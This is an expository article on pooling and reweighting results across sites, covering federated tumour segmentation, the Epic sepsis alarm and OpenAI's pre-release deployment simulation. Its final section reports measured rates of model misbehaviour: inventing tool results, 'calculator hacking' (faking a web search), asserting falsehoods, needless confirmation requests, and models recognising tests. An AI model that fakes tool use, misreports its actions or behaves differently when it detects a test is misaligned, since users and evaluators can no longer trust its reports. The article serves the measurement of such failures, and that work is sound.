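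Manthe and colleagues stopped training after about 20 hours of simulated time, so the scores partly reflect how fast each method learns. This may explain why the wrong weights gave a better average. In a separate experiment, meant to show the effect of the differences between hospitals, they shuffled the training scans and dealt them out equally to 23 artificial hospitals. Although the hospitals no longer differed systematically, the mean score fell to 0.878. They attribute this mainly to the loss of the two large hospitals, whose big updates had driven the training. With five artificial hospitals, the mean was 0.897. Together, these results suggest that giving large hospitals extra weight speeds up training if their scans resemble most of the others, but in this case the hospitals with unusual patients did worse as a result.

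SCAFFOLD, which corrects each local step, improved the average without this trade-off, though it doubled the data sent. It offered no benefit in a smaller experiment with 278 patients. Training the FedAvg model further, separately for hospitals 12 to 15 and for the rest, raised the mean to 0.896 and significantly improved results at those four hospitals. But choosing the right model for a new patient requires the tumour's grade, which doctors often don't know when they take the scan.

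### The 2024 challenge

The FeTS project also runs competitions in which teams propose better ways to combine the hospitals' models. *The MICCAI Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) Challenge 2024* (Linardos, Pati and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on 570 hidden test cases. The teams could change each hospital's weight, the choice of hospitals in each round and the training settings, but not the network. Speed of learning counted for a third of the final ranking.

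The overall winner, FedPOD, had mean Dice scores between 0.733 and 0.761 for the three regions. These scores are not comparable with those in the table above because the test cases and time limits differed from those of Manthe and colleagues. A related method, FedPID, came first on segmentation quality alone. It weights each hospital by its number of scans, the latest fall in its loss and the total fall since the first round. Unlike FedPOD, it excludes outliers.

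Leaving out a hospital gives it a weight of zero, which may improve average performance while harming that hospital's patients. Linardos and colleagues warn that two other entries, which favour models similar to the average, may overlook smaller institutions. Their results include no scores by hospital and no plain FedAvg baseline, so the competition provides little evidence on whether the winning methods reduced the losses that Manthe and colleagues found.

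The weights will matter even more in the 2027 edition. *The Federated Tumor Segmentation and Classification (FeTS++) Challenge* (Tang, Pitarch-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes training data from 26 hospitals with between 4 and 542 cases each. One task is to distinguish gliomas from meningiomas, another type of brain tumour, but 18 of the hospitals have only one of the two types. Giving one of these hospitals a low weight could therefore reduce the influence of its tumour type on the model.

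### Clients that seldom or never take part

FedNova can correct for unequal work only among clients that send updates. In *Who Trains Matters*, Morishita (2026) distinguishes two reasons a client might be missing. It may never have enrolled, for instance because its device is too old or its owner refused consent. Or it may have enrolled but be unavailable in a given round, perhaps because its battery is low.

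Suppose the target population consists of 100 city clinics and 100 rural clinics, all of which should count equally. City clinics enrol with probability 0.8 and, once enrolled, join a given round with probability 0.5. For rural clinics the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.25.

| | City clinics | Rural clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | 100 | 100 |
| Enrolled | 80 | 20 |
| Present in an average round | 40 | 5 |
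| Weight without correction | 89% | 11% |
| Weight after correcting for availability | 80% | 20% |
| Weight after correcting for both | 50% | 50% |

Morishita's correction, FedIPW, divides each update by the probability that the client is both enrolled and available. That probability is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for a city clinic and 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 for a rural one, so each rural update is multiplied by 20 and each city update by 2.5. If the server corrects only for availability, the weights reflect the mix of enrolled clinics, which is still four-fifths urban. Large weights also add noise, because about five rural clinics determine half of each update.

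The correction depends on two assumptions. *Positivity*, also called overlap, means that every relevant kind of client has some chance of taking part. *Ignorability* means that participants and non-participants with the same recorded characteristics would send the same update on average. If rural clinics with reliable internet enrol more often than other rural clinics and also see different patients, recording only that a clinic is rural is not enough to satisfy ignorability.

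The server also needs information about clients that never enrolled. If it has only summary figures, such as the share of clinics in each region, it can weight the enrolled clinics to match those figures. This removes only the bias that the summaries capture.

Morishita proves that wrong weights can leave an error that further rounds never remove. The bound on this error grows with the square of the relative error in the weights and with the differences between clients. In simulations with a simple classifier, FedAvg settled on a model that suited the selected clients, and correcting for availability closed only part of the gap. FedIPW came close to a version that used the true probabilities. Matching summary figures also helped, but became unreliable when the figures were too inaccurate. The simulations favoured both corrections because the recorded characteristics that determined enrolment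 also explained much of the difference between clients.

Often the server does not know how likely each client is to respond. Rahimi and Kalogerias (2026) show in *FEDERAGE* that plain averaging then minimises a loss that weights each client by its average share of the updates that arrive. Their method changes the local training and keeps the server's averaging the same. Clients put extra weight on batches whose loss exceeds a threshold, on the theory that a model trained mostly without a client will do badly on that client's data.

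The experiment used 30 clients, three of which responded per round, and was set up so that the clients with the rarest kinds of image responded least often. On pictures of clothing, FedAvg was 61.8% accurate, SCAFFOLD 77.4% and FEDERAGE 84.0%. On a harder set of photographs, FedAvg and SCAFFOLD were both 50.6% accurate and FEDERAGE 56.3%. The convergence proof covers only convex losses, so it does not apply to neural networks.

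FEDERAGE works without participation probabilities, but it can correct only part of the imbalance. Its formula caps the weight on any batch at (1 − γ) + γ/α times the original, where α is the fraction of worst losses it concentrates on and γ is how strongly it does so. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the cap is 5.5 times. A client with 0.1% of the weight can therefore rise to at most 0.55%, and one that never responds stays at zero. Because the method raises weights based on high loss rather than absence, it may also give more weight to a client whose data are mislabelled.

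### Hidden weights in safety reviews

Similar hidden weights can arise in a safety evaluation, even though nobody trains the model, when deployments differ in how much they log, review or share. Suppose deployments A and B each have 100,000 conversations. A reviews a random 2% of them and finds 10 failures among 2,000, a rate of 0.5%. B reviews a random 8% and finds 8 failures among 8,000, a rate of 0.1%. The pooled rate among reviewed conversations is 18/10,000, or 0.18%. A and B are used equally, but B has 80% of the weight because it reviewed four times as many conversations.

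If the developer recorded how many conversations each deployment had and how many were reviewed, it can correct for this. Ten failures in a 2% sample suggest 500 in total, and 8 in an 8% sample suggest 100. The estimate for both deployments together is 600/200,000, or 0.3%. Without those counts, the developer would see only 10 failures from one deployment and 8 from the other, and might conclude that they were about equally safe.

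Pooling safety results can also count a deployment's size twice. If every deployment reviews 1% of its conversations, the large ones already supply more of the sample. An analyst who then weights each reviewed conversation by its deployment's total traffic repeats the double weighting of the brain-scan experiment. Two deployments with 90% and 10% of the traffic would get 98.8% and 1.2% of the weight.

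Evaluators have an easier task than the server in federated learning. A failure rate is a mean for a fixed model, so they can change each hospital's weight after collecting the data, and again for another target population. Changing the clients' weights in federated learning generally means training again. Hospitals can also keep their scans private during an evaluation, as long as they report a score and a number of cases. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* describes a platform for such tests. The FeTS challenge used it to evaluate 41 models at 32 sites on six continents.

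The arithmetic is still valid only if the reviewed conversations represent the rest. If A's reviewers looked only at conversations that a filter had flagged, dividing by 2% would probably overstate its failures. Customers' agreement to share their logs also works like enrolment. If only some agree, a random sample of the shared logs gives the failure rate for those customers, and the developer needs further information to estimate it for everyone else.

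No reweighting can recover the failure rate of a deployment that supplied no data, just as no averaging method can make up for the missing scans of a hospital that never took part. Unreported incidents create a similar gap. The evaluator can still calculate how much the missing data could change the overall rate. Suppose complete records cover 90% of all use and show a failure rate of 0.2%. If the other 10% of use had no failures, the overall rate would be 0.18%, and if every use in that 10% failed, it would be 10.18%. To narrow that range, the evaluator has to get data from the missing deployments or assume that they resemble the ones that reported.

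## A sepsis alarm in many hospitals: pooling accuracy and alert thresholds

American hospitals that adopted the Epic Sepsis Model largely assumed that they resembled the few hospitals that supplied its data. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large supplier of patient-record software, released the model in 2018. Several times an hour, the model uses each patient's record to calculate a risk score between 0 and 100. If the score reaches the hospital's chosen threshold, the software alerts the staff.

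### The first version

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, report that Epic built the first version on pooled data from three health care organisations. Hundreds of hospitals then adopted it. In a Healthcare Innovation article, researchers who tested the model attribute its spread to loose federal regulation and to how easily hospitals could add it to their records software.

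Epic had tested the model at three sites and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with a tie counting as half. A perfect model scores 1 and a coin toss 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on any alert threshold.

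In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUROC of 0.63 for Epic's model across 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre. With an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained part of the gap between this result and Epic's own in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. He said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the Michigan team defined sepsis and its onset differently.

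Kamran and colleagues later showed how much timing alone could change the model's measured accuracy. They took 77,582 hospitalisations at the same medical centre and represented each by its highest score. When they counted every score up to discharge, the AUROC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they excluded scores from after the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded scores from after the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

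### The average hospital and the next one

Patel and colleagues combined 11 AUROCs for the first version, each based on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The values ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, with a pooled mean of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). Epic's entire range is above that interval.

They also reported an I² of 99.7%. This index measures *heterogeneity*, the part of the variation between results that comes from real differences between sites. In a simple form,

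I² = τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where τ² is the variance of the sites' true AUROCs and σ² is the typical variance due to sampling error. An I² of 99.7% therefore means that chance explains almost none of the variation among the 11 results. It does not say how large the variation is. If the true AUROCs of some hospitals had a standard deviation of only 0.01, I² would be 50% with a standard error of 0.01 at each hospital, and 99% with a standard error of 0.001. With enough patients, even trivial differences push the index towards 100%.

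A hospital that is considering the model needs to know how well it might work there. A *prediction interval* answers this by giving the range in which the true result of another, comparable site should fall. Its usual form is

mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of the mean and t is a multiplier of about 2 for a 95% interval. Adding more sites shrinks SE but not τ, so the prediction interval stays wide if the sites really differ. The 11 published AUROCs have a standard deviation of 0.063, which gives a prediction interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.80. A new hospital could therefore get anything from a coin toss to a result in the middle of Epic's range. Even this estimate is shaky, because nine of the 11 values come from one network of hospitals and the other two from overlapping periods at Michigan.

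The same gap appears in a wider review of sepsis models from many developers. Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, pooled 34 reports and found a mean AUROC of 0.913, with a confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.933 and a prediction interval of 0.660 to 0.983. Several reports reused the same public datasets, but keeping only one report per dataset family hardly changed the mean or the prediction interval.

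Similarly, an AI developer with failure rates from dozens of customers could know the mean very precisely and still be unable to tell the next customer much about what failure rate to expect. A customer with some data of its own can combine them with the others' results through partial pooling, which the section on driverless cars explains.

### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can train further on data from their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, and more than 100 organisations still used the first version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Georgia and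 MetroHealth in Ohio.

At each site, they looked for the threshold that gave a *sensitivity* of 60%, meaning that the alarm flags 60% of the patients who develop sepsis. *Specificity* is the share of the other patients that the alarm doesn't flag. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who develop sepsis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
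| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 1,345 (4.1%) | 2,326 (6.4%) | 1,880 (3.5%) | 1,850 (1.8%) |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Version 2 beat version 1 at every site. But the AUROCs differed between sites by far more than chance would explain, since their confidence intervals extend only about 0.01 either way.

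The 60% is also calculated from a different share of each site's sepsis cases. Epic considers scores from the first hour unreliable if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. They made up 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 9.8% at Emory. If we count them as missed, the thresholds in the table catch about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

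All four health systems had fine-tuned version 2 on data from their own past patients before the study began, so the table describes four related models. As in federated learning, they trained on local data and shared no patient data, but they did not average their models or thresholds.

### What an average threshold would do

The mean of the four thresholds is 28.75. Sensitivity can only fall as the threshold rises, so this value would catch fewer than 60% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, where the threshold for 60% sensitivity is 14. It would catch more than 60% at Emory and MetroHealth, but with more false alarms. It would catch about 60% only at Oregon, where the threshold is 29.

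This is the closest counterpart to client drift in measuring a deployed system, and it matches the case where each client reaches its own best point before the server averages. As with the message filter's thresholds, each site's number is right for its own data, but the average may not be right for all the patients together.

Averaging the thresholds could leave Michigan's sensitivity far below the 60% target, according to a rough calculation. The calculation assumes that the share of sepsis patients scoring above a threshold is 100% at a threshold of zero and falls exponentially as the threshold rises, at a rate fitted to each site's actual threshold. A common threshold of 28.75 would then catch 35% of cases at Michigan, 60% in Oregon, 67% at Emory and 66% at MetroHealth, or 59% across all four sites. Catching exactly 60% overall would require a common threshold of about 27.6, and Michigan's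 sensitivity would still be only 36%.

On these assumptions, averaging the thresholds causes only a small error overall. Using one threshold for all four sites is the larger problem, and calculating that threshold perfectly would not solve it. The overall sensitivity would not show this problem, because the extra cases caught at Emory and MetroHealth nearly offset those missed at Michigan.

Fine-tuning also means that a score of 30 may not represent the same risk at every site. Averaging the thresholds of separately tuned models is a bit like averaging the pass marks of four different exams. For the same reason, we cannot tell how much of the gap between 14 and 37 comes from the patients and how much from the tuning.

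Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* by studying one locally trained copy of version 2 across the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham. The threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all 198,494 encounters, but 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department. So a threshold fitted to the complete data, without any averaging, can still be badly wrong for an important group of patients.

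The same threshold can also give very different sensitivity and specificity in different populations. Patel and colleagues give the example of another Epic model, which predicts death within a year or so. At a threshold of 45, it had a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 70% among patients with metastatic cancer at Stanford. Among people aged 65 or older in the south-eastern United States, the figures were 23% and 98%.

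Epic recommends a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation of version 2, according to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They tested that threshold at three Tufts hospitals without fine-tuning the model and found a sensitivity of 62%. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the same threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and at least 60% at the other three sites. Patel and colleagues recommend that each hospital set its own threshold, based on the benefits and drawbacks of alerts there. An AI company that supplies one content filter to many customers could likewise recommend that each customer set its own threshold, as long as someone checks what each threshold lets through.

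### One predictive value for four hospitals

Predictive values are easier to pool because they are proportions. At the thresholds in the table, the alarm catches about 4,440 of the 7,401 sepsis cases and, based on the specificities, raises about 16,600 false alarms. The pooled positive predictive value is therefore about 4,440/21,040, or 0.21. Each site's weight in this average is its share of the flagged patients. Michigan has 14% of the encounters but about 29% of the flagged patients, because its specificity is the lowest.

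The pooled value is correct for the combined data, but the rate in Oregon is about twice the rate at Michigan. Staff at Michigan would have to check nearly eight flagged patients to find one who develops sepsis, while staff in Oregon would have to check about four. An administrator who planned for the pooled rate of about one in five would assign too few nurses at Michigan.

The weights also depend on how long each site collected data, which was two months at Emory and more than 17 in Oregon. Giving every site equal time would shift much of the weight to Emory, but the pooled value would stay at about 0.21.

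A low predictive value can reflect a low sepsis rate rather than a worse model. MetroHealth had a higher AUROC and specificity than Oregon but a lower predictive value, because only 1.8% of its patients had sepsis, compared with 6.4% in Oregon. If MetroHealth had Oregon's sepsis rate and kept its own sensitivity and specificity, its predictive value would be about 0.5. That assumption is doubtful, because a hospital with more sepsis probably also has sicker patients without sepsis, who are harder to tell apart from those with it.

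### Counts that hospitals could share

AUROCs are harder to pool. An AUROC is a mean over pairs of patients, and the pooled version includes pairs from different hospitals. If hospital i has mᵢ of the M sepsis patients and hospital j has nⱼ of the N other patients, then

pooled AUROC = Σᵢ Σⱼ (mᵢ/M)(nⱼ/N) Aᵢⱼ,

where Aᵢⱼ is the probability that a sepsis patient from hospital i has a higher score than another patient from hospital j. A hospital that analyses only its own data can report Aᵢᵢ, but not how its patients compare with anyone else's. In the four-site study, only a quarter of all possible pairs come from the same site. No set of weights on the four published AUROCs can supply the other three quarters.

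Suppose hospital A gives all its sepsis patients a score of 30 and everyone else 10, while hospital B gives 70 and 50. The scores have an AUROC of 1 at each hospital. If the hospitals are the same size and half the patients at each have sepsis, the pooled AUROC is 0.75, because A's sepsis patients score lower than B's patients without sepsis.

The pooled figure can also be higher than most of its parts. At Mass General Brigham, the overall AUROC was 0.89, but it was 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for 74% of sepsis cases. About 70% of the patients without sepsis had gone home from the emergency department, and many of them were presumably easy to rank below a very ill patient in a hospital bed. The overall AUROC mostly measures comparisons like this, between patients in different types of encounter. The average of the AUROCs within each type, weighted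 by sepsis cases, is only 0.77.

Hospitals could make exact pooling possible by sharing counts. If the scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, each hospital can report how many patients with sepsis had each value as their highest score, and do the same for patients without sepsis, for a total of 202 counts. Anyone can then add up the hospitals' counts and calculate the pooled sensitivity, specificity and predictive value at every threshold, as well as the pooled AUROC.

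Broader score bands, such as 0–9 and 10–19, would need fewer numbers, but the results would be exact only for thresholds at the edge of a band. The AUROC would be uncertain by at most half the share of pairs in which both patients fall into the same band.

To allow reweighting, each hospital would send a separate table for every stratum, such as emergency admissions or surgical patients. A central analyst could then apply any target mix and try every threshold without asking for more data. By contrast, the remedy suggested earlier for the message filter, in which a head office proposes one threshold at a time, might take several exchanges. With finer strata, however, a table is more likely to show only one sepsis patient in a small group, which might identify that patient. Hospitals may therefore have to merge groups or bands before sharing.

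The counts are comparable only if the hospitals define sepsis in the same way. Dutta and colleagues applied three official definitions to the same scores and patients and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. Where hospitals have fine-tuned their models separately, the summed tables describe how the collection of models performs under a common threshold, not how any single model performs.

The pooled AUROC may not be worth the effort anyway, because a nurse in Cleveland never has to decide whether a patient there needs attention more urgently than one in Portland. The AUROC within the hospital is more relevant to that nurse, and an average of the site AUROCs reasonably summarizes how well the model ranks patients within a hospital. The tables of counts are more useful for choosing thresholds and predicting the number of alerts.

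### Case mix and unequal results

Even with good counts, a lower AUROC at one hospital doesn't show that the model performs worse on similar patients there. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the first version across more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. Wong and colleagues saw a similar pattern in version 2, which did best at the two sites where most sepsis began in the emergency department.

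*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) explains why such gaps are normal. A disaggregated evaluation reports results separately for each subgroup. Even with unlimited, perfectly representative data, the best possible predictor will usually perform differently across subgroups if their members differ, because some subgroups contain more cases that are hard to predict.

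One proposed comparison controls for case mix, building on the work of Cai and colleagues. For hospitals, an analyst would reweight the patients from all sites to match one hospital's case mix, then compare the model's performance on this reweighted group with its performance at that hospital. If a single model serves every site, and patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same risk everywhere, the two results should differ only by chance.

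Pfohl and colleagues tried this with American census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. Recorded characteristics explained much of the difference in how well a model predicted income, but less of the difference for a model that predicted who had public health insurance.

A model that produces random scores would pass this test, because it does equally badly on both sets of patients. Agreement therefore suggests that case mix explains the gap, but not that the model is good. After separate fine-tuning, two patients with identical records can also get different scores at different hospitals. A gap may then remain after the adjustment, even if patients' true risk depends on their records in the same way everywhere, unless every hospital's model is as good as it could be.

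Selection is even harder to correct. Wong and colleagues could count sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so a patient with unrecognised sepsis would count as not having it. If one hospital misses more sepsis than another, that alone could make its results look better or worse. Reweighting the existing records would not reveal this without an assumption about which cases are missing.

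The unit of analysis can affect measured accuracy as much as the choice of hospital. Tuttle and colleagues evaluated version 2 in two ways on the same 31,951 hospitalisations. Their patient-level analysis used one score per hospitalisation and gave an AUROC of 0.86. Their prediction-level analysis repeated the test every hour, taking the highest score from the previous two hours and checking whether sepsis began in the next eight. The weighted average of these hourly AUROCs was 0.62. The positive predictive value was 14.5% in the patient-level analysis, or about six false alerts for every true one, and 4% in the prediction-level analysis, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

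Tuttle and colleagues attribute much of the gap to how patient-level analysis selects scores. They took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score in the whole stay for everyone else. Patients without sepsis typically stayed less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm, while those with sepsis typically stayed almost a week. The patient-level analysis also ignored sepsis patients' false alarms from more than eight hours before onset.

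The hourly analysis also compares patients only with others at the same hour of their stay, much as a within-hospital AUROC compares patients only with others at the same hospital. Both alerts and sepsis were most common soon after arrival, so a model's AUROC could be higher in an analysis pooled across hours partly because the model gave new arrivals higher scores. This may help explain why Dutta and colleagues, who also used an eight-hour horizon, found a prediction-level AUROC of 0.84. But they had trained the model locally, and Tuttle and colleagues had not, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

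Hospital policy can also change the measured accuracy. Many hospitals mute further alerts for some hours after the first one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the prediction-level AUROC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alarms blocked later alerts that would have been correct. Two hospitals with identical models and patients could therefore report different accuracy if they mute alerts for different lengths of time.

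## ChatGPT traffic: using one population's conversations to estimate failure rates in another

Hospitals measured the sepsis alarm on their own patients after adopting it. An AI developer wants to know a new model's failure rate before release, when the model has no real users yet, so it has to use conversations from another population, such as the previous model's users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for ChatGPT and compares its forecasts with what happened after release.

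The estimated failure rate can be wrong if the test conversations differ from those the new model will have, or if the model behaves differently in the test than in real use. Client drift can't contribute to the error because the method doesn't average models.

### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues call the method *deployment simulation*. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest. The part that remains is the *prefix*.
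2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any to the list of known ones.
4. For each kind on the list, write fixed instructions for a grader, which is itself a language model, and count the replies that it marks. Their share of all replies is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model, and compare the rates.

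The forecast combines the new model's behaviour with the old model's mix of conversations, as does the 0.2375% figure in the invented example of medical and coding chats. Only one reply per conversation is new, so the method can't show how users would react to the new model. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with "Thinking" models of the GPT-5 series, which reason at length before answering. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, conversations with file attachments, and all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The forecasts therefore describe consumer chats without attachments, and a bank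 that builds a product on the API can't assume they apply to its customers.

Real conversations have another advantage over invented test questions, because models often recognise a test and may behave differently in one. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from an evaluation, it classified 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. The rate was at least 98.9% for six groups of standard tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured failure rate will be too low even if the test has the right mix of topics.

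### Forecasts and outcomes

OpenAI's usual safety tests for disallowed content use difficult prompts, which are real messages that led earlier models to misbehave. GPT-5.2 produced harassing content for 19% of the difficult harassment prompts, but in only 0.056% of its replies in actual use. These tests can still show whether a new model is better or worse than the last one, and Williams and colleagues compared how well the tests and simulation do this.

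The comparison covered nine kinds of disallowed content over three successive releases. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were on extremism, where they produced no failures from any of the models and so gave no prediction. Excluding extremism, simulation was right on 9 of 10 changes and the difficult prompts on 7. On the 14 smaller changes, simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, neither much better than chance.

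Predicting the rates themselves was harder. Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 and compared their forecasts with a very simple baseline, which assumed that each rate would be the same as for GPT-5.2. The table shows six of the 20 kinds, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
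| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Claiming first-hand experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Presenting known falsehoods as fact | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. GPT-5.1 was the first model to do this, and a simulation would have revealed it before release. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast a large fall in calculator hacking, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

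Simulation forecast the failure rate more accurately than last time's rate did in 11 of the 20 categories. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The planned statistical test scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of failures, then averaged the scores over the 20 categories. Simulation's average was slightly worse, with a p-value of 0.66, so there is no evidence that it forecasts better overall. Frequent behaviours dominate this average. The loss on known falsehoods cancelled the large gain from forecasting false tool results correctly, and calculator hacking added a further loss.

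Williams and colleagues made forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, then improved their software and made new ones after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The original forecasts did no better than a baseline that assumed the previous rate (p = 0.64). The revised ones seemed to do better at first (p = 0.20), until the team found a copying error that had made the baseline look worse than it was.

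Simulation was more accurate than rates estimated from the difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories. The p-value was 0.047, but Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they had to correct the comparison after seeing the outcomes. Difficult prompts are a poor basis for estimating rates. For example, GPT-5.4 had no failures on those about non-violent crime, which led to a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4, and simulation had forecast 12.0.

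### Changed conversations and a changed environment

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the test environment makes the model behave differently. Williams and colleagues separated these two errors by running a second simulation after GPT-5.4's release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own real traffic. If the environment were perfect, this would reproduce the real rate. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

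forecast / real rate = (rate on old prefixes / rate on new prefixes) × (rate on new prefixes / real rate).

Both rates in the first ratio come from simulations with GPT-5.4, so it measures the effect of the changed conversations. The second ratio measures the effect of the environment. The two effects can partly cancel. If old conversations make a rate look 50% too high and the environment halves it, the forecast is only 25% too low.

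The environment was the main cause of error in the worst forecasts. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking forecast.

Williams and colleagues suspect that most of this error arose because they ran the model through different software from that used for real customers, a mismatch they have since fixed. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search gives different results a month later and nobody can let an unreleased model edit a customer's files. These differences in the environment cause a conditional shift, which reweighting can't remove.

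The change in conversations mattered less, perhaps because they had little time to change. The GPT-5.2 conversations were from December and January, the GPT-5.4 ones were from March, and both came from the same part of the same product. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the result might be quite different for a model that could suddenly do much more. They also found that failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although OpenAI was changing the models' instructions at the time. They now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

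For coding agents, the researchers replaced the tools with another language model that generated the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. A third model saw a real and a simulated version of each final turn and had to pick the real one. At first, it mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, when the simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that date, past tool responses and read-only network services.

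OpenAI has since used simulation before releases. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that 0.056% of the model's replies might violate the harassment policy without other safeguards. The card describes the method as experimental and its estimates as sometimes significantly biased, and says that simulated coding tasks from employees do not directly measure safety for outside customers. For a later model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a simulation with more than 54,000 such tasks.

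A developer could try to correct for the environment by simulating the old model on its own traffic. If the simulation found only half of the real failures, the developer would double the forecast for the new model. This works only if the environment distorts both models' behaviour equally. Calculator hacking depends on how a model uses its browser, so even a small change in the model could make the correction wrong.

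### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulations for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with 100,000 WildChat conversations. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when the simulations used recent private data. They were right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

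That is surprisingly good for conversations that were two or three years old. Outsiders have another disadvantage because, unlike OpenAI's graders, they can't read a model's private reasoning when judging whether it was deceptive. Without that reasoning, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

A companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), covers a slightly larger experiment, with five models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour, so its figures don't match those in the paper. Sheahan and Carroll single out six kinds as most relevant to agents, such as inventing tool results and claiming to work in the background. The errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the others.

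A few very large errors probably account for much of the 37. The post also gives an average error of 3.6 for all eight categories of misaligned behaviour, including the six agentic ones, so the two figures can't come from the same kind of average. Still, it makes sense that WildChat would do worse on agentic behaviour. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are just a greeting. Few resemble a session in which an agent searches the web and runs programs. The real rates in this comparison also came from ChatGPT, where agentic work is much rarer than in Codex, so the post doesn't show how large WildChat's error would be for a coding agent.

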